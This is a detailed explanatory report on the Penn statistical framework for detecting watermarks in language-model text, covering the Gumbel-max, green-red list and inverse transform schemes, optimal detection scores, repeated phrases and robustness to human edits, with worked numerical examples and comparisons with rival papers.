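# The Penn statistical framework for detecting watermarks in text from large language models

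## How text watermarks work and how detection becomes a statistical test

A text watermark is a hidden statistical pattern in the output of a large language model. The company that runs the model builds the pattern into how the model picks each word, and anyone with the secret key can later test a passage for it. The passage should look like ordinary prose to a reader without the key.

This kind of detection is probabilistic because text without a watermark sometimes shows the pattern by chance. In *A Statistical Framework of Watermarks for Large Language Models*, Li, Ruan and colleagues (2024) developed a general theory of how often that happens and how often a test misses a real watermark. Xiang Li, Huiyuan Wang, Qi Long and Weijie Su were at the University of Pennsylvania, and Feng Ruan was at Northwestern. They posted the paper on arXiv in April 2024, and the Annals of Statistics published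 it in February 2025 (volume 53, issue 1). Their acknowledgments list grants from the National Institutes of Health and the National Science Foundation, a Meta faculty award and Wharton AI for Business. No documented link connects the paper to Penn's ASSET Center, an engineering centre for trustworthy AI.

Li and colleagues study what a verifier can prove with existing watermarking schemes, rather than proposing a new one. They argue that the older approach, which detects machine text by its stylistic traces, has become steadily less effective as models have improved. That approach also relies on assumptions about how people and machines write, which may not hold for the person under suspicion. With a watermark, the provider controls the random numbers used to generate the text, so a verifier can calculate the risk of a false accusation in advance.

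### Tokens, probabilities and the key

A language model generates text one token at a time. Each token is a word or a piece of a word, or a punctuation mark. "Hello, world!" might be split into four tokens: two words, a comma and an exclamation mark. The LLaMA models have a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. At each step, the model computes a next-token distribution, which gives every token in the vocabulary a probability based on the prompt and the text generated so far. Ordinarily, the model then draws the next token at random from that distribution.

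The provider adds the watermark when its software randomly draws each token. The software uses a pseudorandom number instead of a fresh random one, and a hash function computes this number from the secret key and the preceding tokens (the last five, for example). The number looks random without the key, but anyone who has the key can recompute it from the text alone. A fixed rule, called the decoder, uses the number and the next-token distribution to choose a token. None of this requires retraining the model. Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text also changes only the sampling step (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024, *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*).

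Li and colleagues illustrate the principle with a toy model that has two tokens, 0 and 1. Suppose 0 has probability 0.7. The decoder takes a pseudorandom number ζ between 0 and 1 and returns 0 if ζ is at most 0.7, and 1 otherwise. Over many draws 0 still comes up 70% of the time, so the token frequencies don't reveal the watermark. But a verifier who recomputes each ζ will find lower values next to the 0s and higher values next to the 1s. The verifier can score each token w as (2w − 1)(2ζ − 1), which is positive when a 0 is paired with a ζ below 0.5 or a 1 with a ζ above 0.5. The score averages zero in text written without the key and 2p(1 − p) in watermarked text, where p is the probability of token 0. That is 0.42 in this example, 0.5 when the tokens are equally likely, and only 0.02 when p is 0.99. When one continuation is nearly certain, there is almost nothing to detect, and every scheme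 below has the same weakness.

The toy watermark is unbiased, meaning that each token keeps exactly the probability the model gave it when averaged over the pseudorandom numbers. Su considers this property very important, though one of the best-known schemes lacks it. Su told Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's publication, that if a watermark changes the writing even a little, "it defeats the point."

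### Three ways to pick a token

That scheme is the green-red list watermark that Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues introduced in *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023), where they first called the lists whitelists and blacklists. Before each new token, the software hashes the previous one and uses the result to split the vocabulary at random into a green part and a red part. A private version also includes the secret key in the hash. The simplest rule bans red tokens, but this ruins predictable text because "Obama" may well be red after "Barack". A softer rule adds a constant δ to the raw scores of the green tokens before the model turns scores into probabilities. With δ = 2, this multiplies the odds of a green token against a red one by about 7.4. If two tokens are equally likely and only one is green, the green token's probability rises from 50% to 88%. If the red token starts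 at 99% and the green one at 1%, the red token's probability falls only to 93%.

The same pair of tokens shows why the scheme is biased. The model gave one token a probability of 99%, but its average probability over the two ways of colouring the pair is about 96.5%.

To detect the watermark, the verifier rebuilds the lists and counts green tokens. Suppose a text has 200 tokens and half the vocabulary is green at each step. A writer who doesn't know the lists should use about 100 green tokens, with a standard deviation of √(200 × ½ × ½) = √50, or roughly 7.07. If the verifier finds 128, then z = (128 − 100)/√50, about 3.96. On the usual normal approximation, chance produces a count that high about 4 times in 100,000. Kirchenbauer and colleagues illustrate their test with a cut-off of z = 4, which corresponds to 3 in 100,000, so this text would fall just short of being flagged. Watermarked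 text usually scores well above the cut-off. With δ = 2 and a small open model called OPT-1.3B, their 200-token samples averaged 159.5 green tokens, and the test detected 98.4% of them. The samples it missed were mostly predictable passages, typically ones where the model was reproducing memorised text.

The Gumbel-max watermark comes from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, and OpenAI has implemented it internally, according to Li and colleagues. Every token in the vocabulary gets a pseudorandom number U between 0 and 1, and the decoder picks the token with the largest value of log(U)/P, where P is the token's probability. Logarithms of numbers below 1 are negative, so dividing by a small P makes the value much more negative, and an unlikely token needs a U very close to 1 to be picked. Suppose three tokens have probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the key yields U values of 0.5, 0.9 and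 0.7. The ratios are −1.16, −0.35 and −3.57, so the decoder picks the second token even though the first was twice as likely under the model.

This rule selects each token with exactly the probability the model assigns it. For each token, −log(U)/P behaves like a random waiting time that is exponentially distributed with rate P, and the wait with rate P ends first with probability P. Li and colleagues also prove that any unbiased decoder that ranks each token by a function of its own P and U, and stays consistent when two tokens are merged into one, must produce the same ranking.

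The verifier looks up the U that belongs to each token in the text. Without a watermark, these values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and average 0.5. A watermark shifts them towards 1, because a high U makes a token more likely to be chosen. The watermarked average is 0.70 in the three-token example, 0.98 with fifty equally likely tokens, and 0.5 when a single token is certain. Aaronson's detection rule adds up −log(1 − U) over the text, and each term grows steeply as U approaches 1.

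Kuditipudi and colleagues proposed the inverse transform watermark in 2023. The key yields a random shuffle of the vocabulary and a single number U. The decoder lays the tokens end to end along a line from 0 to 1 in their shuffled order, gives each a stretch as long as its probability, and picks the token whose stretch contains U. A stretch of length P contains U with probability P, so the scheme is unbiased.

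A verifier can rebuild the shuffle and U but cannot know how long the stretches were. The test therefore compares U with the token's rank in the shuffled order, rescaled so that the first token is at 0 and the last at 1. In unwatermarked text the two are independent, and with a large vocabulary the gap between them averages one third. In watermarked text a high U tends to go with a high rank, so the gap shrinks. The exact amount is hard to calculate because the formula runs over every possible shuffle of the vocabulary. Li and colleagues solved it for the limit of a very large vocabulary in which one token has probability 1 − Δ and every other token has a tiny one. In that limit, the gap never exceeds 1 − Δ and averages (1 − Δ)/3.

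| Scheme | How it picks a token | Unbiased? | What the verifier computes per token | Without the watermark | With the watermark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green-red list | Raises the odds of green tokens, then samples | No | Whether the token is green | Green at the rate of the list's share, e.g. half | Green more often |
| Gumbel-max | Takes the largest log(U)/P | Yes | The token's own U | Even spread from 0 to 1 | Leans towards 1 |
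| Inverse transform | Finds the token whose stretch contains U | Yes | Gap between U and the token's shuffled rank | Averages about one third | Smaller |

### The two hypotheses and what they assume

Li and colleagues treat detection as a hypothesis test. The null hypothesis is that a human wrote the text, and the alternative is that a watermarked model generated it. The false positive rate, or Type I error, is the chance of flagging unwatermarked text, and the false negative rate, or Type II error, is the chance of missing watermarked text. For a student accused of cheating, a false positive is the more serious error, and the framework fixes its rate first.

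The verifier tests for a watermark made with a particular key, so "human" is a little too narrow for the null hypothesis. The null hypothesis also covers text from a different model run by someone without the key.

The calculation needs a working assumption about the hash function, namely that the pseudorandom numbers behave like independent draws from one known distribution, each independent of the tokens before it. Taken literally this is false, since the key and the preceding tokens determine every number completely. Cryptography supplies something weaker that is usually good enough: nobody without the key can tell the numbers from truly random ones with any feasible amount of computing. (A phrase that occurs twice does reuse its numbers, a problem that later papers had to repair.)

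Detection also relies on a working assumption that, given the text so far, a human's next token is independent of the pseudorandom number at that position. This is easy to accept for people composing their own sentences, because they could violate it only by repeatedly happening to choose words that a secret calculation had just given high numbers.

### Why the ideal test is out of reach

By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no test with the same false positive rate misses less often than one based on the likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the data are under each hypothesis. Because the watermark decoder is deterministic, a verifier who knew every next-token distribution could rerun it step by step. A single mismatch would rule out a verbatim output of the watermarked model. For this purpose, Li and colleagues treat the human as someone who also draws words from a distribution. If every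 token matched, the likelihood of the text under the null, relative to the alternative, would therefore be the product of the tokens' probabilities. Twenty matching tokens with probability one half each would bring that product below one in a million.

But the verifier does not know the distributions, because they depend on the prompt and the prompt does not come with the text. A professor checking an essay could have full access to the model and still not know the student's prompt.

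The verifier does not know the next-token probabilities, so it discards some information by reducing each token and its pseudorandom number to a pivotal statistic, a single quantity whose distribution in unwatermarked text does not depend on those probabilities. One such statistic is the U of the observed token, which is uniform without a watermark however likely the token was. The gap in the inverse transform scheme and the colour of a token in the green-red scheme are also pivotal.

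The pivotal statistic discards some evidence. With Gumbel-max and a vocabulary of 32,000, the verifier keeps one pseudorandom number per step and ignores the other 31,999. Suppose the token in the text had U = 0.6 while an equally plausible rival had 0.99. The watermarked decoder would have picked the rival, so the choice is strong evidence against a watermark, but the pivotal statistic is 0.6, which mildly favours one.

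Not every pivotal statistic is useful. In the toy model, ζ alone has a known distribution in human text, but it has the same distribution in watermarked text. A good statistic's distribution has to shift in the same direction whenever the watermark is present, whatever the model's probabilities. Li and colleagues find such statistics separately for each watermarking scheme. Choosing the best one is a non-convex optimisation problem that they say they cannot currently solve.

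### Summing the scores

The verifier now applies a score function h to each pivotal statistic, adds up the results and flags the text if the total reaches a threshold. The threshold depends on the number of tokens n and on the false positive rate that the verifier will accept. If h has mean μ and standard deviation σ in unwatermarked text, then for long texts the threshold is approximately

nμ + cσ√n,

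where c comes from the normal distribution and equals 1.645 for a false positive rate of 5%. The green-red test follows the same pattern, with a score of 1 for green and 0 for red.

Aaronson's score for each token, −log(1 − U), has mean 1 and standard deviation 1 in unwatermarked text. For 200 tokens and a 5% false positive rate, the threshold for the total score is 200 + 1.645 × √200, or about 223. Watermarked text with two equally likely tokens at every step would average 300, well above the threshold. If every step had only one possible token, watermarked text would average 200, the same as unwatermarked text.

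The normal approximation is accurate enough at 5% but gets worse at the stricter levels needed to accuse someone. At a nominal rate of 1 in 10,000, the formula gives a threshold of about 253 for the same text, but the true false positive rate is closer to 2.7 in 10,000. With Aaronson's score, the verifier can avoid this error by computing the threshold from a gamma distribution, which the total in unwatermarked text follows exactly. For other scores, the verifier can estimate the threshold by simulating from the known null distribution.

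The verifier can set this threshold without knowing the prompt, the model or its probabilities. The false negative rate and the best choice of h still depend on those probabilities.

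## Which detection rule is best: the theorems

A verifier can hold false positives at 5% with almost any score function, so the better score is the one that misses watermarked text less often. How often a score misses depends on next-token distributions the verifier never sees. Li and colleagues therefore assume only that each distribution belongs to some class, and judge a score by how well it does on the worst distribution in that class.

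### How fast missed detections fall

The framework compares scores by their efficiency rate, R. By Theorem 2.1, if every next-token distribution in a text of n tokens belongs to the class, the false negative rate falls at least as fast as e^(−Rn), to first order in the exponent. For long texts, a score with twice the rate needs about half as many tokens to reduce missed detections to a given level.

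The proof uses a Chernoff bound, a standard way to bound the chance that a sum strays far from its average. For any positive number θ, the chance that a watermarked text's total score falls short of the threshold is at most e^(θ × threshold) times a product with one factor per token, the average of e^(−θh). Li and colleagues replace each factor with the largest value that the class allows, then pick the θ that makes the bound tightest. This gives

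R = −min over θ ≥ 0 of [θ·E₀(h) + max over P of log E_P(e^(−θh))],

where E₀ is an average over unwatermarked text and E_P an average over watermarked text with next-token distribution P.

The formula for R does not include the false positive rate, because that rate affects only the part of the threshold that grows like √n, which becomes negligible next to n as the text gets longer. This makes R convenient for comparing scores, but it is a poor guide to the error rate on a single page.

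### Why the verifier must assume something

If the verifier assumes nothing about the model, the class includes distributions that give one token a probability of 1. The watermark is undetectable under these distributions, so R is zero for every score.

Li and colleagues exclude these cases with a condition they call Δ-regularity. A next-token distribution is Δ-regular if no token has a probability above 1 − Δ. With Δ = 0.1, for example, no token can have a probability above 90%.

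They checked how often this held for ChatGPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model now several generations old. They gave it twenty open-ended questions written by ChatGPT-4, on topics like happiness and which historical period to live in, and recorded the probability of the most likely token at 4,997 steps of its answers. Of these next-token distributions, 81.36% were 0.001-regular and 70.28% were 0.01-regular. In 56.85%, the top token had a probability above about 0.82. Code or legal boilerplate would probably leave a model less choice, so the shares of regular distributions may be on the high side.

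Even in this sample, nearly a fifth of the steps fell outside the 0.001-regular class. According to a proposition in the preprint, the rate for such a mixed text is at least γR if a fraction γ of the steps is in the class, whatever the other steps are. The proof is invalid because it uses a separate θ for each group of steps, while the Chernoff bound requires one θ for the whole text. The proposition itself is false for the Gumbel-max watermark when each token is scored by log(U). If every step offers two equally likely tokens, the rate is 0.307. If only half the steps do and the next token is certain at the rest, the rate should be at least 0.153 under the proposition, but it is about 0.040. The certain tokens add noise to the total and no signal, so predictable stretches lower the rate by more than their share of the text.

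### Finding the worst case

The best score solves a minimax problem in which the verifier chooses h to maximize the smallest value of R over all distributions in the class. Such problems are often intractable, but Li and colleagues solved this one exactly for Gumbel-max.

Let U be the pseudorandom number of the token that appears in the text. In watermarked text, the chance that U is at most r is the sum of P·r^(1/P) over all tokens. Each term is a convex function of P, so its graph curves upwards. For any score that rises with U, the quantity the opponent wants to maximise is a weighted sum of these terms, so it is convex too. A convex function over a region like the Δ-regular class reaches its maximum at a corner.

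At a corner, as many tokens as possible have probability 1 − Δ, and one more token has whatever probability is left. For Δ = 0.1 that gives (0.9, 0.1), and for Δ = 0.6 it gives (0.4, 0.4, 0.2). The corners differ only in which tokens get which probabilities, so the opponent effectively has only one choice.

Once the worst distribution is known, the Neyman–Pearson lemma supplies the best score against it, which is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. This score rises with r, as the corner argument requires, so neither side can gain by changing its choice. Theorem 3.2 gives the formula:

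h(r) = log(k·r^(Δ/(1−Δ)) + r^(s/(1−s))),

where k is 1/(1 − Δ) rounded down to a whole number and s = k(1 − Δ).

### A worked example

With Δ = 0.1, the worst distribution is (0.9, 0.1) and the optimal score is log(r^(1/9) + r^9). The table compares this score with Aaronson's score and log r, another score from the literature. Only the differences within a column matter, because adding a constant to every score raises the threshold by the same amount.

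| U of the token | Optimal score for Δ = 0.1 | Aaronson's −log(1 − r) | log r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −0.51 | 0.01 | −4.61 |
| 0.5 | −0.07 | 0.69 | −0.69 |
| 0.9 | 0.32 | 2.30 | −0.11 |
| 0.99 | 0.65 | 4.61 | −0.01 |
| 0.999 | 0.69 | 6.91 | −0.00 |

The optimal score never exceeds log 2, or about 0.69, because in this worst case a U close to 1 is only twice as likely with the watermark as without it. Aaronson's score has no upper limit, so a few tokens whose U happens to be very close to 1 can add a lot to the total for unwatermarked text. The verifier has to set a higher threshold to allow for them.

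Calculating R numerically from its formula gives 0.0288 for the optimal score, 0.0265 for Aaronson's and 0.0181 for log r. So Aaronson's rule needs about 9% more tokens than the optimal one in the long run. The relative gap is wider for more predictable text. At Δ = 0.01, the same calculation gives about 0.0019 for the optimal score and 0.0010 for Aaronson's.

These rates are exponents and do not give the error rate for a text of a particular length. For 200 tokens and Aaronson's score, e^(−0.0265 × 200) is about 0.5%. But a normal approximation gives a false negative rate of about 5%, ten times higher, when the false positive rate is 5% and every step has the worst distribution. The gap arises because the √n part of the threshold still matters a great deal at this length.

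### Aaronson's score against log r

Theorem 3.3 compares the existing scores. Aaronson's has the higher rate when Δ is between 0.001 and about 0.178, and log r has the higher rate from there up to 0.99. Log r does better at large Δ because no token is ever close to certain, so low values of U are rare in watermarked text, and log r penalises them heavily. At Δ = 0.5, the rate for log r is 0.307, and a similar calculation gives 0.132 for Aaronson's score.

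The optimal score beats both except at isolated values of Δ, although the theorem omits this exception. At Δ = 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on, the worst distribution makes a few tokens equally likely, and the optimal score reduces to a multiple of log r plus a constant, so log r is also optimal.

The crossover explains the cut-off of 0.82 in the ChatGPT measurement. More than half of the measured distributions were in the range where Aaronson's score is better than log r in theory. This fits earlier experiments, where Aaronson's score usually did better.

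### The inverse transform watermark

For the inverse transform watermark, Li and colleagues had to make more assumptions, namely that the vocabulary size tends to infinity and that at most one token is likely. In this limit, the gap between U and the token's shuffled rank never exceeds 1 − Δ in watermarked text. In unwatermarked text it does so with probability Δ², or on average once in a hundred tokens when Δ = 0.1.

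One large gap is then enough to rule out the watermark. The optimal score assigns minus infinity to such a gap, and Theorem 4.2 shows that the rate becomes infinite as a cap on the score's size is lifted. This result holds in the limit, but real vocabularies are finite and models often spread probability over several plausible words, so watermarked text can produce a large gap too. The infinite penalty also means the score has no finite mean, so the usual threshold formula fails and the verifier has to find the threshold by simulation.

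### What "optimal" means here

The Gumbel-max score is optimal for a verifier who adds up one fixed function of U, has already chosen Δ, and wants the best guarantee against the worst distribution in the class. If any of these conditions changes, a different rule may be optimal.

The most important caveat is that the "optimal" rule is optimal only for the worst case, and can do much worse than Aaronson's on other text. Suppose the model gives one token 90% and spreads the other 10% evenly over a vocabulary of 32,000, instead of putting it all on one rival. Whenever the watermark picks one of those unlikely tokens, its U is extremely close to 1. Aaronson's score is unbounded, so it makes full use of these values, and its rate is about 0.09 by direct calculation, compared with about 0.05 for the score tuned to Δ = 0.1. Both rates exceed their guarantees. *Refined Detection for Gumbel Watermarking*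 (2026) raises the related objection that a worst-case guarantee leaves it unclear whether the rule is close to the best possible for the text at hand.

A larger Δ guarantees a faster rate, but fewer steps meet the condition it sets. Li and colleagues recommend using prior knowledge of the model to choose Δ. *On the Empirical Power of Goodness-of-Fit Tests in Watermark Detection* (2025) set Δ to 0.2 for Gumbel-max in its experiments. It also examines rules that compare the whole distribution of U values with a uniform one instead of summing scores. The minimax solution depends on fresh pseudorandom numbers at every step. When some of them repeat, according to *Optimal Detection for Language Watermarks with Pseudorandom Collision* (2025), there is a middle range of Δ in which no pair of choices is stable for both sides.

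### Why the theorems do not rank the schemes

Li and colleagues advise against using R to decide whether Aaronson's watermark is better than the green-red lists of Kirchenbauer and colleagues. They say a direct comparison would be very sensitive to the class of distributions chosen, and different watermarks may work best in different conditions.

*Towards Optimal Statistical Watermarking* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) reports figures from the MarkMyWords benchmark for the average number of tokens needed to detect each watermark in text from Llama2-7B-chat, with a false positive rate below 2%. Whether Aaronson's scheme or green-red lists needed fewer tokens depended on the temperature, a setting that makes a model's choices more predictable when it is low. At temperature 1, Aaronson's scheme needed 93 tokens and green-red lists needed 136. At 0.7, Aaronson's scheme needed 190 and green-red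 lists needed 77, and at 0.3 the figures were 890 and 63.

The green-red scheme does well on predictable text partly because it changes the model's probabilities, so a ranking based on detection alone ignores this distortion. In *Towards Better Statistical Understanding of Watermarking LLMs*, Cai, Liu and colleagues (2024) looked for the smallest distortion that raises the average probability of green tokens by a given amount. They found that adding the same constant δ to every green token at every step, as the original scheme does, achieves this minimum. The right δ is still hard to find because it depends on the prompt. *Beyond Heuristic Tuning* derives formulas that link such settings to detection power and distortion, so that a provider can choose the settings without trial and error.

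### Green-red lists without the bias

A provider can also keep the lists and remove the bias, using a method from *Debiasing Watermarks for Large Language Models via Maximal Coupling* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2024). Xiang Li and Weijie Su, who worked on the Penn framework, co-wrote the paper. The method uses the key to produce a green list and a number ζ between 0 and 1. Suppose the green tokens have a total probability of 0.6. If ζ is at most 0.6, the software draws a green token in proportion to the model's own probabilities. Otherwise, it draws a red token in the same way. Averaged over ζ, every token keeps its original probability. This is the toy watermark from the start of the report, with the two lists in place of the two tokens.

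Counting green tokens no longer helps detect the watermark, because they appear as often as in unwatermarked text. The verifier uses the ζ values instead. For green tokens in this example, ζ averages 0.5 in unwatermarked text and 0.3 in watermarked text. The software still draws the token at random from the chosen list. Gumbel-max has no such random draw, which can make its text repetitive.

Xie and colleagues also found that when only a small share of tokens still carries the watermark, a test called higher criticism can detect it in cases where a simple sum of the ζ values fails. Higher criticism sorts the values and looks for an excess of small ones at any point in the list. This result is for very long texts, though, and in their simulations the sum often did better on short ones.

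### Rival theories of the best test

A few months before the Penn paper was posted, Huang and colleagues posted a paper asking how well any watermark and test could work together. For an unbiased watermark, the lowest possible false negative rate depends only on the false positive rate α and the probabilities of whole texts. It is the sum of (probability − α) over all texts whose probability exceeds α. If the model has a million equally likely answers and α is 1%, this sum is zero, so with the best watermark and test every output can be detected. If the model gives one answer 90% of the time, at least 89% of outputs escape detection at the same α.

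To reach this limit, the verifier needs the model and the prompt. Without them, the false negative rate can rise by as much as 1/e, or about 37 percentage points. Li and colleagues criticise the approach because this extra error does not vanish and because the test needs exponentially large sets of texts. The size of these sets is a serious practical problem. The criticism of the error is less fair, because the 37-point figure comes from a class with no restrictions, for which the Penn rate is zero. When Huang and colleagues require a minimum amount of randomness per token, their extra error also becomes negligible for long texts.

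Huang and colleagues then calculated how many tokens a test needs when each has entropy h, a measure of how unpredictable it is. The best possible number grows like log(1/h)/h as h shrinks, while they give 1/h² for earlier schemes, including Aaronson's. For small Δ, a calculation from Theorem 3.2 gives the optimal Penn score a worst-case rate of about 0.18Δ, which corresponds to the slower growth, log(1/h)/h. So part of the gap that Huang and colleagues attributed to existing watermarks comes from the scores used to detect them.

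He, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretically Grounded Framework for LLM Watermarking*, object that the Penn approach optimises the detector for a given watermark without optimising the watermark itself. They design the two together, and presented the work at NeurIPS 2025. Their best watermark adapts its pseudorandom values to the model's probabilities at each step. In the practical version, DAWA, the key selects a value that matches a particular token, but no token can be matched more than 20% of the time. If the model is 90% sure of a word, 20% goes to the matching value and the remaining 70% to a blank value that the detector does not count. Predictable words therefore add little evidence against a human writer who uses them.

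The verifier has to reconstruct those values without the prompt, so it runs a smaller language model over the text to estimate the probabilities. In tests on 200-token news passages from Llama2-13B, DAWA detected 99.8% of watermarked texts at a 1% false positive rate, against 99.3% for Gumbel-max. He et al. report a larger advantage at much stricter false positive rates. Unlike the Penn rules, which need only the key and the text, DAWA also requires a suitable second model.

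## Experiments on model-written, repeated and edited text

The theorems apply to very long texts and worst-case distributions, so they don't show how well a score works on a few hundred tokens from an actual model. Li and colleagues tested their scores in a simulation and then on two small open models.

### The original tests

The simulation used an artificial vocabulary of 1,000 tokens. To measure false positives, Li and colleagues generated 5,000 sequences of tokens picked uniformly at random and ran each test with a target rate of 5%. The observed rates mostly fell between 4% and 6%. The exception was an older score that records only whether U is above a fixed cut-off. Its rate got close to 5% only with more than 300 tokens.

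In the watermarked sequences, the top token's probability was drawn at random between 0.5 and 0.999 at each step, and the other 999 tokens shared the rest equally. The scores derived from the theory missed the fewest watermarked sequences for both the Gumbel-max and inverse transform watermarks. Among the older Gumbel-max scores, Aaronson's did best, followed by log r and then the cut-off score.

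The derived Gumbel-max score's performance here depends heavily on the choice of Δ. By direct calculation, at a step where the top token has a probability of 75%, the middle of the simulated range, one watermarked token raises Aaronson's total by about 2.1 times the score's standard deviation in unwatermarked text. The figure for the derived score is about 3.1 with Δ = 0.01, but only 0.9 with Δ = 0.1. A verifier who chose Δ = 0.1 would probably have done better with Aaronson's score.

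The model tests used OPT-1.3B, which Meta released in 2022, and Sheared-LLaMA-2.7B, from 2023. Both models continued news-like passages from C4, a large collection of web pages, at the low temperature of 0.1. Each error rate came from 500 texts. The false positive rate again mostly stayed between 4% and 6%, especially beyond 100 tokens. With 500 texts, chance alone can move the observed rate by about two percentage points, so this is a fairly loose check.

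The derived scores missed the fewest OPT-1.3B texts. On Sheared-LLaMA-2.7B, Li and colleagues describe them as comparable to existing methods. The gain over Aaronson's score seems small. In *Robust Detection of Watermarks for Large Language Models Under Human Edits*, Li, Ruan and colleagues (2024) ran a similar test on OPT-1.3B at the same temperature, with 400 tokens and a 1% false positive rate. The existing rules missed about 60% of watermarked texts, and the derived score with Δ = 0.1 did only slightly better than Aaronson's. They also tried Δ = 0.2 and 0.3, which did worse.

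None of the original false positive tests used human writing. The simulation used random tokens, and the model tests used unwatermarked output from the same models. In theory, the source of the unwatermarked text doesn't affect the false positive rate when the test uses pivotal statistics. The 2024 paper on human edits tested this on 5,000 texts from C4 and found false positive rates between 0.6% and 1.4%, against a target of 1%.

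Later tests in *On the Empirical Power of Goodness-of-Fit Tests in Watermark Detection* used somewhat newer and larger models, including OPT-13B and Llama 3.1-8B, which Meta released in 2024. These models are far smaller and weaker than the leading models of late 2026, whose output may be either more or less predictable than theirs.

### Repeated phrases

Li and colleagues assumed that the software hashes all the preceding text, which never repeats exactly, to get the fresh pseudorandom numbers that the theory requires. Their experiments, like most practical schemes, hashed only a short window of preceding tokens. A short window limits the damage from editing because a changed word affects only the few tokens after it. If the software hashed the whole text, one changed word near the start would destroy the watermark in everything that followed.

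The drawback is that the same window can occur twice and produce the same pseudorandom number, which is called a pseudorandom collision. Collisions are most common in code, lists and other predictable text, but people also repeat themselves. *Optimal Detection for Language Watermarks with Pseudorandom Collision* gives the example of Mark Antony's speech in *Julius Caesar*, which repeats that Brutus is an honourable man.

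If the same token also follows the repeated window, the verifier gets the same pivotal statistic again and counts one piece of evidence twice. Suppose a 200-token text has 120 statistics that occur once and 40 that occur twice. The usual threshold formula uses a variance of 200σ², but the true variance is 120σ² + 40 × 4σ² = 280σ², so the true standard deviation is about 18% larger than the formula's. Under a normal approximation, a nominal false positive rate of 1% becomes about 2.5%, and one of 1 in 10,000 becomes about 8 in 10,000.

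The paper's simulations gave a similar result. With 15% to 20% of the data repeated, existing rules had false positive rates of around 3% at a 1% target. The rates also rose well above the target in 1,000-token texts from unwatermarked OPT-1.3B at a temperature of 0.1. The figure's caption calls these texts human-written, but the supplement describes them as model output. It is unclear why the rates stayed so close to the target in the original tests, which used the same model and temperature.

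The fix is to group the statistics into minimal units, the smallest groups that can be treated as independent of one another. Suppose the window "the cat sat on the" occurs three times, followed by "mat", "mat" and "floor". In Gumbel-max each token has its own U, so the two statistics for "mat" are identical and form one minimal unit, while the statistic for "floor" is independent of them and forms another.

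A second copy of the same number adds no new value of U, so the optimal Gumbel-max score uses one copy per unit. This supports the common practice of discarding repeats, but the number of copies still carries a little information. For small Δ, the best score for a repeated value is a multiple of log r, and the multiplier falls from 2Δ/(1 − Δ) for two copies towards Δ/(1 − Δ) for many. Discarding repeats and scoring every remaining value the same way is therefore nearly, but not exactly, optimal.

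With the inverse transform watermark, the gaps for "mat" and "floor" depend on the same U, so all three positions form a single minimal unit. If the two words have shuffled ranks of 0.1 and 0.9, their gaps must add up to at least 0.8 for any U. A verifier can discard the second "mat" without losing information, but treating the two remaining gaps as independent gives the wrong probabilities, so the optimal rule scores them jointly.

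After removing repeats, the researchers found false positive rates between 0.6% and 1.4% on 2,000 human-written texts, again at a 1% target. In the simulations, removing repeats reduced detection power little or not at all. The new rules did better than the old ones on OPT-1.3B when the verifier chose a separate Δ for each unit. The verifier estimated these values by running the text through OPT-1.3B without the original prompt, so it needs access to a model, as with DAWA. The evidence for the improvement also comes from only 200 watermarked texts.

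### Human edits

An edit removes more of the watermark than the number of changed tokens suggests. With a window of five tokens, a token's statistic carries the watermark only if that token and the five before it are unchanged. If a person changes 5% of the tokens at random, about 74% of positions (0.95⁶) meet this condition, and the rest look like unwatermarked text.

Li and colleagues measured how editing affects detection in 1,000 passages of 400 tokens, generated by OPT-1.3B at a temperature of 0.3. At a 1% false positive rate, the detection rate fell from 87.8% without edits to 64.7% when they replaced 5% of the tokens with synonyms. Under worst-case edits to 5% of the tokens, it fell to 30.2%. The worst case assumes that the editor has the secret key, which an ordinary user would not have.

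The Penn researchers model an edited text as a mixture in which a share ε of the tokens still carries the watermark and the rest is noise. Summing the scores adds noise from every token, including those that carry no signal. They instead use a truncated goodness-of-fit test (Tr-GoF), which searches for the part of the range of scores where the watermark is most visible.

The test converts each U to a p-value, 1 − U, and sorts the results. In unwatermarked text, about 1% of the p-values should be below 0.01, 2% below 0.02, and so on. Tr-GoF compares the observed and expected shares at each point, using a formula that adjusts for random variation there, and takes the largest excess. The parameter s selects the formula, and s = 2 gives a version of higher criticism. The test ignores shortfalls and can also leave out the most extreme p-values so that one or two of them cannot decide the result.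 The verifier finds the threshold by simulation.

Suppose a 400-token text has 12 p-values below 0.01 instead of the expected 4, and the rest are spread evenly. The count below 0.01 is about 4 standard deviations above its mean, while Aaronson's total is only about 1.9 standard deviations above its mean. Tr-GoF needs a higher threshold than a test at a single point because it searches many points, but the example shows that a sum can obscure an excess of very small p-values.

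### The detection boundary

To compare the two approaches, Li and colleagues assume that the watermark weakens as the text gets longer. In a text of n tokens, the share that still carry the watermark is about n^(−p), and the top token's probability is about 1 − n^(−q). A larger p means heavier editing, and a larger q means more predictable text. Both of Tr-GoF's error rates tend to zero if q + 2p < 1. If q + 2p > 1, no test based on the pivotal statistics does better than guessing in the limit. Sum rules with a fixed score succeed only if q + p < 1/2.

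A rough argument explains both conditions. Most of the evidence comes from steps where the watermark picked an unlikely token and survives, and there are about n × n^(−p) × n^(−q) of these. A sum includes noise from all n tokens, which is of order √n, so the number of these steps must exceed that, which requires p + q < 1/2. The U values at these steps tend to lie within about n^(−q) of 1. Tr-GoF can use that narrow range alone, where the noise is only of order √(n × n^(−q)), and the same comparison gives q + 2p < 1.

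At p = q = 0.3, q + 2p is 0.9 and q + p is 0.6, so Tr-GoF succeeds and sum rules fail given enough text, but the text must be extremely long for this difference to show. With 10,000 tokens, about 6% still carry the watermark and the top token has a probability of about 94%. If a single other token has all the remaining probability, the watermark shifts Aaronson's total by about 1.2 standard deviations, and the excess in the top 6% of U values is about 1 standard deviation. Both are too small for reliable detection. By the rough argument above, Tr-GoF's signal-to-noise ratio grows like n^0.05, so doubling it takes a text about a million times as long.

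Tr-GoF has another theoretical advantage when the watermark does not fade, meaning that ε and Δ stay constant. It achieves the best possible efficiency rate without knowing either value, whereas the optimal sum rule needs the right Δ and is no longer optimal once someone edits the text. The theorem covers values of s between 0 and 1, but the model experiments used 1, 1.5 and 2.

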